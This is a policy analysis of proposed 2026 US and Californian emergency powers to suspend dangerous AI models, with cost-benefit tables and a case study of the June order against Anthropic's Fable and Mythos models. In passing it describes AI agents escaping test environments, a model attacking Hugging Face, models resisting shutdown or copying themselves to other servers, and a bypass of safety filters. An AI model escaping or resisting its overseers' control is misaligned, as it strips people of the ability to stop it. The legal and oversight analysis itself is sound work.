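The table uses the earlier example of a model that, if dangerous, has a 10% chance each week of causing a $20 billion loss, or an average loss of $2 billion per week. The costs and the shares of risk are illustrative. Information and tests prevent harm only indirectly, by helping officials and developers make better decisions.

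| Measure | Cost per week | Share of the expected loss removed | Worth taking above | Better than the row above when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand logs and test results | $0.1 million | 2% | 0.25% | – |
| Require extra outside tests | $1 million | 10% | 0.5% | 0.56% |
| Limit hacking functions to vetted users | $10 million | 50% | 1% | 1.1% |
| Suspend the model | $50 million | 100% | 2.5% | 4% |

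The last column compares each measure's additional cost with its additional benefit. Suspension is better than doing nothing above 2.5%, but it costs $40 million a week more than access limits and removes only the remaining half of the risk, so it is better than access limits only above 4%. An authority that compared suspension only with inaction would therefore suspend too often. At 3%, for example, suspension saves $10 million a week after costs, but access limits save $20 million.

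*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) similarly uses expected harm to compare ways of releasing the most advanced models, given their hacking abilities in June 2026. It finds that public access carries too much expected harm, even with ordinary strong safeguards. Access for trusted customers might be acceptable if independent audits confirmed that identity checks, monitoring and other protections worked. Only internal use was clearly below the proposed limit. The figures rest on assumed scenarios, which the study says researchers should replace with historical data and audited results. The conclusion about internal use looks optimistic after July's attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's internal model was the main attacker.

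A halt to internal use protects mainly against a model's escape or misbehaviour during the company's own work. A halt to training also stops the model from becoming more capable. Both can be very expensive, since engineers may rely on the model and the developer's computers may stand idle. A halt that cost $200 million a week and fully removed a danger of the size in the table would be worth taking if the probability of that danger were above 10%. The authority would also need evidence that the model could do harm inside the company, because evidence that customers might misuse it would support only a halt to release.

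Halting no longer works once enough people have copies of the weights. If suspending the developer's own service removed only 2% of the risk, the formula would give a threshold of 125%. No probability can be that high, so the suspension would not be justified even if the model were certainly dangerous. The authority would do better to warn likely targets, help them repair their systems and ask hosting services to remove copies, which might at least slow the spread.

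### What early action costs

Suspending a model affects its customers as well as its developer's revenue. Many customers can switch to another model, so they lose only the difference between the two. That may be a small inconvenience for a programmer, but months of progress for a researcher whose work depends on the newest model. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) explains why officials may overlook these effects. People dislike losses more than they value equal gains, so they notice the harm a new technology might cause but neglect the benefits they would miss without it.

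Early action can also weaken defenders. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them before attackers exploit them. One solution is to let selected defenders use the model first. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) analyzes such a head start and weighs it against the drawbacks of delay and the chance that others obtain a substitute elsewhere. Under its assumptions, if a defender needs six months on average to put the model to use, a three-month head start gives a 39% chance of finishing in time, and a one-year head start gives an 86% chance. A brief suspension that also cut off defenders could leave them worse prepared when a similar model appeared elsewhere.

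An order that makes one company wait may help its competitors. If customers move to a rival with weaker safeguards, the order reduces risk less than officials expected and could even increase it. A domestic authority can reduce this problem by applying the same test to every comparable model, but it may have no power over a foreign developer. This is a stronger objection to a long halt to training than to a two-week suspension of one product.

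False alarms also reduce trust in the authority. If an authority suspends ten models that each have a 10% chance of being dangerous, it should expect about nine to be harmless. The suspensions may still be worthwhile, but the developers of the harmless models and their customers will see only their losses. They may resist the next order, and legislators may take away the power to suspend models. An authority can protect its credibility by ending the order promptly when the evidence improves and by publishing its risk estimate when it acts. If it announced a 10% risk, finding that the model was harmless doesn't prove that the suspension was a mistake.

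### What waiting costs

The main cost of waiting is the harm that early action would have prevented, and victims may never recover their losses.

Waiting also makes later action more expensive, as Collingridge observed about technology in general. If growing dependence on a model raised the weekly cost of suspension from $50 million to $200 million, the threshold in the table would rise from 2.5% to 10%. A danger that justified suspension in the first month might no longer justify it a year later, even if the evidence and the possible harm were unchanged.

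A disaster could also lead to bad laws. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes how new technologies repeatedly provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation. He argues the resulting laws often suppress experimentation and protect established companies. He uses this history to argue for less technology-specific regulation, but it also supports modest early measures. A legislature that already had test results and a limited emergency power would be under less pressure to pass a sweeping law in the weeks after an attack.

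### The dispute over precaution

Sunstein mainly criticizes the strongest form of the precautionary principle, which requires regulation even without proof that significant harm is likely and makes the developer prove that an activity is safe. He objects that this principle "leads in no direction at all", because both action and inaction create risks. For example, suspending a model might stop some attacks but might also leave hospitals with flaws that the model would have found. A rule against every unproven risk would forbid both releasing the model and suspending it.

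Sunstein accepts that even a low risk can justify regulation, and compares sensible precautions to insurance. He objects to considering only one of the risks. The action threshold largely answers this objection, provided that officials also weigh the dangers created by the restriction.

Sunstein later made exceptions for the worst cases. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes that when regulators lack information about an irreversible harm, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) supports precautions against worst-case scenarios for three reasons. People sometimes underestimate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians may delay precautions because the costs come now and the benefits much later. And sometimes nobody can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes.

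These exceptions matter because critics of AI regulation also rely on Sunstein. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) answers critics who want to postpone rules on existential risk until regulators know more. It points out that Sunstein thinks "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense" when a risk may be catastrophic and its probability is unknown. But his exception does not settle how large the margin should be or whether a particular AI model's risks count as catastrophic.

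Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding strong evidence before any regulation can prevent that evidence from appearing. Developers decide what to disclose, some harms are hard to measure, and a system can work well until its first disaster. Casper and colleagues cite the space shuttle Challenger, which made nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes in a row are weak evidence of safety, since they would happen about 5% of the time even if each flight had a 28% chance of failing.

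They also compare calls for more evidence about AI with the way the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. This comparison is a good reason to check who funds a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is wrong. People with no financial interest can also doubt that AI is dangerous.

Their more useful argument rests on a distinction between rules about what developers may do and rules about how they do it. Limited knowledge can justify postponing the first kind, such as a ban on releasing certain models, but it is a reason to adopt the second kind, such as duties to register models, assess risks and report incidents, because these produce the missing knowledge. Casper and colleagues propose 15 such measures, most of which belong on the lowest steps of the ladder. They consider the downside of registration practically negligible. That is plausible,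 though reporting duties can give companies a reason to look less hard for problems.

Dickinson makes a serious case for relying mainly on general law, which mostly acts on harm that someone can show. He argues that courts can already award damages for injuries and punish fraud, and can adapt these principles as cases arise. He says legislators have to guess how a technology will develop, and the largest companies have the most influence over the resulting rules, which agencies then struggle to update. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, adds that risk rules can't prevent harms that nobody can foresee, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns.

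Dickinson argues persuasively against detailed permanent rules for technologies whose harms courts can remedy. The printing presses, comic books and lifts in his history fit that description fairly well. But his examples are mostly overreactions. Governments have also responded too slowly to real dangers, including asbestos and sulphur dioxide, as a collection of case studies cited by Sunstein shows. Damages are also a poor remedy for an attack that kills thousands of people, particularly if the developer can't pay.

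General law also allows action before harm occurs, since English courts have long granted injunctions against feared wrongs. Howell's point about unforeseeable harms does not apply to a danger that testers have already found. Her argument and Dickinson's are therefore stronger against a broad licensing law than against a temporary order based on a specific test result.

### When nobody knows the probability

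The formula requires a probability, which may be impossible to estimate reliably for a new AI model. In *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein discusses situations where people can describe the possible outcomes but can't say how likely each one is. He notes that some people see the risk of an AI catastrophe this way.

An article in Lawfare recommends the "maximin" rule for AI, which means choosing the policy with the best worst-case outcome. If the worst result of regulation is slower innovation and the worst result of inaction is a catastrophe, the rule favours regulation. But it ignores how unlikely the catastrophe is, so it could require enormous spending on a remote danger. The result also depends on which outcomes people consider. If they fear that a pause would let a hostile government build the most powerful AI first, they may see a possible catastrophe either way, and the rule may then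 give no clear answer.

An authority can often decide using a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. Suppose credible experts put the chance that the model in the table is dangerous between 2% and 20%. Limiting the hacking functions to vetted users is justified on every estimate, because it is better than extra tests whenever the probability is above 1.1%. Suspension is the better choice only above 4%, so the experts disagree about it. The authority could impose the access limits at once and then look for evidence on whether the probability is above 4%.

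This approach fails when the possible loss is almost unlimited. If L includes human extinction, someone can set L so high that the threshold falls close to zero and almost any restriction passes the test. Opponents can use the same reasoning against a restriction by claiming that it slightly increases the chance of extinction. The result then depends on tiny probabilities that nobody can check. An authority should give these probabilities little weight and look instead for evidence of a specific way the model could cause the harm.

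The formula also adds up gains and losses regardless of who they fall on. A suspension might cost one company $50 million to protect millions of people from a small risk, or a release might make its developer rich while putting people who never use the product at risk. Experts can estimate these amounts, but they have no special authority to decide how much risk some people may impose on others. A legislature should make that choice when it sets the trigger, before officials know which company it will affect.

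## Writing an emergency power: the trigger, the decision-maker and the limits

In the second half of 2026, members of Congress, an AI company and the state of California each proposed powers to stop a dangerous AI model at short notice. None had become law by early December. The proposals cover much the same kinds of disaster, but they differ on who should decide that one is coming, on how much evidence, and how soon a court should review the decision.

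### The proposals and where they stand

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) sets out the most detailed emergency power. It would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders against frontier models. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the House in July.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, focuses on whether a shutdown is technically possible. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), developers of advanced AI would have to maintain ways to suspend or shut down their systems, including by cutting off users. The Department of Homeland Security would issue shutdown orders.

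Three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, have been negotiating another bill. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026) describes a plan under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove that they take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators also discussed giving federal courts a role when the government wants to block a model. The talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*), and any committee vote had to wait until after the November elections. President Trump had already said that existing powers were adequate, so he might not sign such a bill.

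In October Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating its own draft bill among lawmakers. Under the draft, only a federal judge could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request.

California's proposals come from *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the November report that Governor Newsom ordered. According to his announcement, it recommends letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI. The report has no legal force. CalMatters notes that legislators could propose bills from 7 December, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

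The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act will lapse if they have not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to introduce them again.

### What danger counts

The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives defines catastrophic risk by size and by cause. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage or loss. The model must also contribute to it in one of three ways:

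- by giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

Anthropic's draft uses the same threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, but covers fewer causes. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* lists cyberattacks, the creation of biological weapons, and a model that evades its developer's controls. On that description, the draft would not cover help with a chemical weapon.

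California would add a second trigger. Officials could act on either an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans will lose control of a model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The second trigger is easier to apply after a model escapes, because officials would not have to estimate how many people it might have killed.

The FRONTIER Act's new Under Secretary for AI Security could raise the threshold of 10^26 computing operations by regulation but could not lower it. Dangerous models trained with less computing power would therefore stay outside the law until Congress amended it. Letting the Under Secretary also lower the threshold, or add a particular model after tests showed it was dangerous, would fix the problem.

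The bill is also inconsistent about benefits. Outside assessors must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but the Secretary doesn't have to make that comparison before issuing an emergency order. There may be no time for it in a true emergency, but a final order that could keep a widely used model off the market for months should at least include an explanation of why a milder restriction would not be enough.

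### How close the danger must be

The FRONTIER Act defines "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". The risk must be present or impending, but the disaster itself may come later. US courts read "imminent" in the waste law similarly. A model with strong hacking abilities and broken safeguards could therefore qualify before anyone had planned an attack.

On this reading, the word "imminent" excludes very little. Almost any frontier model carries some present risk of a disaster, so the main limit is the requirement that the risk be "foreseeable and material". The bill does not specify how likely a material risk must be. A developer would argue for a high probability, and a judge might agree, because the heading of section 8 describes the power as one for emergencies.

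Anthropic's draft, as Business Today describes it, requires a "foreseeable and imminent danger" of causing harm on the required scale. A judge could more easily read those words as requiring the harm itself to be close. Courts could then reach different results about the same model under two laws with nearly identical wording. Legislators can avoid this by stating whether the harm must be near or whether it is enough that the chance to prevent it will soon be gone.

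### How much proof the authority needs

The FRONTIER Act requires less proof at first than it does later. For a provisional order, the Secretary needs only a "preliminary determination" that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis and main reasons. If the developer requests a hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.

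The bill leaves "adequate evidence" undefined. Federal procurement rules use the same phrase for suspending a government contractor, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. That is easier to meet than the usual civil standard, under which a claim must be more likely true than not. A court might borrow the procurement definition, but Congress could avoid a dispute by defining the phrase in the bill.

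The Secretary must also prepare a technical assessment before making a finding, but only if the department has already published methods for preparing one. A Secretary could avoid this duty by never publishing any methods. A deadline for publishing them would remove the temptation to withhold them.

Accounts of the Californian standard differ. UA.News, relaying the Turkish agency Anadolu, reports it as "compelling evidence". CalMatters describes a power over systems that officials "deem dangerous", which suggests no particular standard, and the governor's announcement refers only to an emergency. The legislature will have to choose the wording, and developers have good reason to lobby for "compelling evidence".

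What officials must prove matters as much as how strong their evidence must be. A trigger can work before harm occurs if it requires strong evidence of a risk, rather than of a coming disaster, which officials will rarely have in time. The flagged model in the earlier example had a 15.5% chance of being dangerous. Good test results support that figure, so officials could have compelling evidence of the risk even though they could not prove that the model is dangerous, since it probably isn't.

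### Agency or judge

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary decides whether to use the emergency power. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but can overrule that official. If an outside assessor finds that a very large developer's model poses an imminent catastrophic risk because its safeguards fall short, the assessor must refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours. A developer is very large if it has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years. The Secretary can also issue orders against smaller frontier developers, but no assessor has to warn the department about them.

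Anthropic's draft also gives evaluators 72 hours to notify the Commerce Department of an imminent risk. The department would then have to persuade a federal district judge in Washington, D.C., before it could suspend the model.

Anthropic has an interest in this rule. The company would be subject to the law, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* In June the government had used export controls to restrict two of its models without first going to a judge. But the draft would also impose testing and outside evaluation on Anthropic, and the company's interest doesn't settle whether judges are the right decision-makers. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI calling the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act.

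Judges are independent of the president and have no departmental interests to protect. They are used to urgent requests and can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if necessary. However, few of them know much about AI, and the government would have to prepare its evidence for court while the danger continued. The Commerce Department has its own AI safety researchers, as Reuters notes, but its main job is to promote American business. The Department of Homeland Security includes the federal agency for civilian cyber defence, which would help more with hacking than with biological weapons.

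In the earlier example of a pause, each day of use carried an expected loss of about $14 million, and each day of suspension cost about $7 million. Waiting three days for a judge's approval would therefore cost about $21 million more than suspending the model at once. But if the suspension was a mistake, letting it run for 45 days instead of seven would cost about $270 million more.

On these figures, speed is valuable at first, but review soon becomes more valuable. A law could therefore let the agency act first and have its order lapse after a week unless a judge extends it. None of the 2026 proposals does this. The FRONTIER Act blocks ordinary court challenges for up to 45 days, while Anthropic's draft would not let the agency act alone at all.

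### What an order may stop

A FRONTIER Act order can cover all or part of a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary can limit it to particular users, purposes or means of access, or make a restriction depend on whether certain safeguards are in place. The Secretary can therefore impose most of the measures between extra testing and a complete halt.

The bill requires the Secretary to lift any part of an order that is no longer needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk, but it does not require the Secretary to choose the mildest measure that would work. Under California's proposal, UA.News reports, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat.

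To stop a developer from evading an order by slightly changing a model and renaming it, the FRONTIER Act extends the order to modified versions and to later models trained largely on the original's outputs. The order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly helps them do what it forbids. It does not bind an unrelated person who downloaded the weights earlier and acts alone. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, the Californian report acknowledges a similar weakness: models already running on other people's servers are hard to disable.

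A company that violates a FRONTIER Act order could be fined up to $10 million a day. A company with yearly revenue of $40 billion takes in about $110 million a day, so it might accept that fine to stay in business. It would be less willing to risk the criminal penalty for deliberate violations, up to ten years in prison. A court must also order compliance once the government shows that someone has violated an order or is about to, and the government does not have to prove irreparable harm, as it usually would.

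An order is of little use if the developer cannot carry it out. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required a shutdown capability, and in September Newsom asked for new recommendations on one, according to a CalMatters story carried by KPBS. Al Bayan describes the result as containment plans, drawn up with cloud providers, for halting training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent specialists would test the plans regularly and check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. This duty is worth adopting even without a power to issue orders, because the developer will usually be the first to need to shut a model down.

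The proposed cap on AI-driven AI development would let officials act earlier than the shutdown power would, before a more powerful model exists. The governor's announcement defines "recursive self-improvement" as an AI model designing its own successor without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate their research, and the state could limit this work if it created a catastrophic risk.

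A cap of this kind would be hard to write. If it applied only to development without human input, a company could avoid it by keeping one employee to approve each step. The computing power used for automated research would be easier to measure, but limiting it would also restrict harmless work, such as fixing software faults. The cap would be based on a forecast about future models, which is weaker evidence than a test result from an existing one, so the state should have to review the cap often.

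### How long an order lasts and who reviews it

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must give the developer notice, a hearing and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, unless the danger leaves no time. In that case the Secretary must explain why in writing and offer the chance promptly afterwards. If the developer waits as long as the bill allows before asking for an expedited hearing, the latest dates are as follows.

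| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The order takes effect when the developer receives it |
| 3 | Congress must have a copy |
| 10 | The developer's time to request an expedited hearing ends |
| 40 | The Secretary must have held the hearing and decided |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

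The deadlines put pressure on the government. A final order is possible only while a provisional one is in force and, if the developer has asked for a hearing, only after the Secretary has decided the case. A Secretary who misses day 45 therefore loses the order and cannot issue another provisional one against the same activity unless the facts have materially changed.

Final orders last 90 days at most. The Secretary can renew them any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts. Every order must state what would end it and, if a repair could remove the danger, what repair is needed. A developer would find this much more useful than a general instruction to make the model safe. The developer can apply at any time to have the order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days.

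Court review is the weakest part of section 8. The Secretary, or a hearing officer chosen by the Secretary, conducts the first hearing. Courts cannot review a provisional order until there is a final one, except on a claim that the law itself or the Secretary's position under it is unconstitutional. If the Secretary lets a provisional order lapse, the developer may never get ordinary court review of it. If a suspension cost $50 million a week, 45 days would cost about $320 million.

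After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court must set a schedule within ten days, but the bill sets no deadline for a decision. The lawsuit does not automatically suspend the order. A judge can normally suspend a government decision during a case if the challenger is likely to win. Under this bill, the judge must first determine that the order is "arbitrary, capricious" or otherwise unlawful, which largely decides the case.

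California would let developers go to court sooner. The order would take effect at once and stay in force during the case, but a developer could ask for a temporary injunction against it. The state would have to lift the order when the danger had passed, although the published accounts mention no fixed expiry date. The legislature should add one, so that the state has to prove the danger remains to extend the order, rather than leaving the developer to prove that it has gone.

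### Exclusive powers

Only section 8 would allow a federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Other laws could be used for this purpose only if they expressly referred to section 8. A developer could ignore any other federal restriction based on such a risk and sue to have it declared invalid. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office presents this exclusivity as part of the bill's basic design. Anthropic's draft similarly bars other federal agencies from acting alone.

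The clause protects developers from conflicting demands by several agencies, and stops officials from using a vaguer law to avoid section 8's procedures. But whether it applies depends on the reason for the action. An administration could still use export controls and say it was worried about foreign access rather than catastrophe. The developer would then have to show that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

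Exclusivity also makes the use of the power depend on one official's judgment. If the Commerce Secretary wrongly concluded that a model was safe, Homeland Security could not act on the same ground, even if it had better evidence.

Both federal texts would override some state law. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers covering disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. Emergency shutdowns are not on this list, so California might keep its proposed power to order them. But it would lose the mandatory audits and faster incident reports it was supposed to use to decide when to act. A court might also decide that a state shutdown order conflicts with the federal system.

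Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* argues that Anthropic has contradicted itself on state authority, because in June the company wrote that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". That statement leaves room for a strong federal law to replace state rules, so the better question is whether a law that lets nobody stop a model without a judge's approval is strong enough to justify replacing them.

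### One model under each proposal

Suppose a developer has trained a model that repeatedly breaks into well-protected simulated networks. In an internal test, one agent escaped its test environment and reached the public internet. The security team cut it off within an hour, and it harmed nobody. The developer has closed the route the agent used, still uses the model internally, and plans to release it on its own servers in a month.

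The Secretary would have a plausible case under the FRONTIER Act. The agent evaded its developer's control, which is one of the causes the Act lists, and the hacking tests suggest that a future escape could do great damage. The risk continues because the model is still in use internally. It would be harder to show a material risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from one incident, since the tests measured neither. The Secretary could probably defend an order that kept the model off the internet and delayed its release until outside testers had checked the repair. To justify a complete halt to training, the Secretary would need more, such as evidence that the model could also escape from its training environment. Because there is a month to spare, the Secretary would also have to notify the developer first, and a successful repair would make the order unnecessary.

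A judge would probably refuse an order under Anthropic's draft because the escape is over, the release is a month away and the company could withdraw the model afterwards. The result might change if the developer planned to publish the weights the next day. Business Today describes the draft as letting a judge block a model's "release or deployment", but the ban on other agencies also covers development and internal use. If the judge's power does not extend to internal use, no federal official could stop the activity that led to the escape.

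In California, the escape might well show a serious risk of losing control. But CalMatters reports that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain its system, and Al Bayan adds that it would also apply when the company cannot. This developer acted within an hour, so the state could order a shutdown only if the repair failed or the company refused to make one.

The Senate plan and the AI Kill Switch Act would be most useful for getting information. Under the Senate plan, Commerce could ask for proof that the repair was a reasonable precaution without showing that a disaster was near. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a working way to shut down the whole system, and stopping one agent doesn't prove that the developer has such a method.

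| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Review | Result for this model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A present or impending risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Commerce Secretary | Agency hearing, then a federal court after a final order | Limits on internet access and release, if the repair is inadequate | Introduced in July; not law |
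| AI Kill Switch Act | None for the duty to maintain a shutdown method | Homeland Security | – | The developer must be able to shut down the whole system | Introduced in July; not law |
| Senate plan | None reported for the demand for proof of reasonable precautions | Commerce Secretary, with courts possibly involved in blocking a model | Federal court | Commerce asks for proof that the repair is adequate | Talks at a standstill in late September; not law |
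| Anthropic's draft | An imminent danger of harm on the same scale, from a shorter list of causes | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | A judge decides before any suspension | Probably no order | In circulation since October; not law |
| California's report | An imminent catastrophic threat or serious risk of lost control, if the developer fails to act | State officials | State order stays in force unless a court suspends it | No shutdown while containment holds | Recommendation; bills possible from 7 December |

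### Harm that moves faster than an order

Some attacks would be over before an authority could respond. The fastest run in the Zero Energy test took just over five hours, far less than an assessor's 72-hour deadline. OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible for the attack on Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. If "imminent" means that an attack is about to begin, an emergency order will nearly always be too late.

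The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this problem because the Secretary can act on a present risk and without notice. An order can also be "defined by reference to the presence or absence of specified facts", so the Secretary could forbid the developer to connect a model to the internet whenever its monitoring system is off. The prohibition would then apply within seconds of the system going off, without a new decision. The Secretary would still need enough evidence to issue the order.

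The developer has to stop an attack that takes five hours, because no wording of the power will enable an official to do it in time. A tested shutdown method is therefore as important as the legal power. An emergency order is useful earlier, when evidence shows that a system's abilities are dangerous and the barriers are weak.

### Serious harm below the floor

The threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion excludes a great deal of harm. In 2017 the WannaCry software attack forced Britain's National Health Service to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments, and the health department put the cost at £92 million, far below $1 billion. Most estimates put WannaCry's worldwide damage in the billions of dollars, so whether a similar attack met the threshold could depend on whether a court treated it as one incident or thousands.

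The floor can also exclude a greater danger while covering a lesser one. A model with a 2% chance of causing a $5 billion loss could satisfy the trigger, while a model with a 50% chance of causing a $500 million loss could not, even though its expected loss is higher ($250 million rather than $100 million).

Supporters of a high floor can answer that emergency orders are drastic and that other laws deal with smaller harms. A clear number also makes it harder for an official to call an ordinary fault a catastrophe. But the other laws do not work well before harm occurs, because the Federal Trade Commission's power is uncertain and most state laws cannot stop a release. Legislators could keep the high floor for complete suspensions and set a lower one for measures such as outside testing and access limits. An official who feared a hospital attack with 30 deaths could then at least restrict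 the model's hacking functions.

### Officials who misuse the power

Critics such as the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, object that officials could abuse an emergency power over AI. The concern is reasonable. The Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February and four months later forced the company to suspend its most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to the Straits Times. Whatever the reasons for those decisions, a developer on bad terms with the White House could fear that a Commerce Secretary whom the president can dismiss would look harder for danger in its models than in a rival's.

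Written reasons, expiry dates and notices to Congress make abuse harder to hide. The FRONTIER Act also gives the developer all the information the Secretary relied on. But only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order have to be published. A provisional order could therefore stop a company's product launch without the public ever seeing the order or a court reviewing it.

Free-speech law may require more. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court considered a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. It held that the censor must bear the burden of proof, can delay a film only briefly without a court's approval, and must ensure a prompt court decision. Courts haven't settled whether publishing a model's weights is speech. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers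 use it to exchange ideas, but that the government has more room to regulate what the code does. Weights have a weaker claim to protection because people can't read them as they read code. Postponing ordinary court review for 45 days would still be an unnecessary legal risk, since a court might decide that publishing weights is speech.

The bill's exception for constitutional claims may not help a company that believes it is the victim of retaliation. The exception covers claims that section 8, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, is unconstitutional, but the company would be complaining that a valid power had been used to punish its opinions. Congress could solve this by letting the company take any provisional order to a judge within a few days, with the order staying in force until the judge ruled. The government already accepts a five-day limit for answering requests for temporary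 relief from surface mining orders.

UA.News reports that a California proposal would require the state's Office of Emergency Services to investigate after every shutdown order, identify lessons and update its safety guidance. These investigations could help the state discover false alarms, which are otherwise hard to recognise. If the same office had advised officials to issue the order, an outside body would be a more credible investigator.

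An official can also abuse the power by refusing to use it against a favoured company. The FRONTIER Act gives the developer a hearing and lets it apply to have the order lifted and sue, but gives nobody a way to challenge a refusal to act. An assessor must report an imminent catastrophic risk, yet the Secretary may ignore the report and does not have to tell Congress about it. The bill should require the Secretary to answer each such report within a few days and to send Congress the reasons for any refusal, in confidence if necessary.

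## Cases in which authorities stopped an AI system early

In June 2026 the US government forced a frontier model offline, although it had no law written for that purpose. Regulators in Italy, Ireland and the United States had already acted against less powerful AI products. Five questions help to judge each case:

- Did the authority have the legal power to act?
- Did it give a reason?
- What evidence did it have?
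- Was the measure no wider than necessary?
- How did the case end?

### The June order against Anthropic's models

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had filters to block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites another source who said only that officials had not objected.

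Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's filters, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026).

The next morning officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to an Anthropic source quoted by Axios, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. Anthropic did not comply, and at 5.21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either version without a licence. Anthropic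 had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both versions for everyone.

### Whether export law covered the order

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal provisions Lutnick relied on. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department can impose such a requirement with immediate effect by sending a private letter to one company.

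The main legal difficulty is that Anthropic's customers never received the model. They sent requests to its servers and got answers back. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

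The department could reply that access allows a foreign laboratory to copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from the version that a computer runs. That is laborious but possible, yet export rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The order also applied to people of every nationality, although the military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries.

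Legal experts disagreed about the order. The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the authority "plausible" before the letter became public. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". The objection about remote access seems strong enough that the government could well have lost, but no court ruled on it. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and claimed "existential" harm. Legion dropped the case once access returned.

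### The reasons and the evidence

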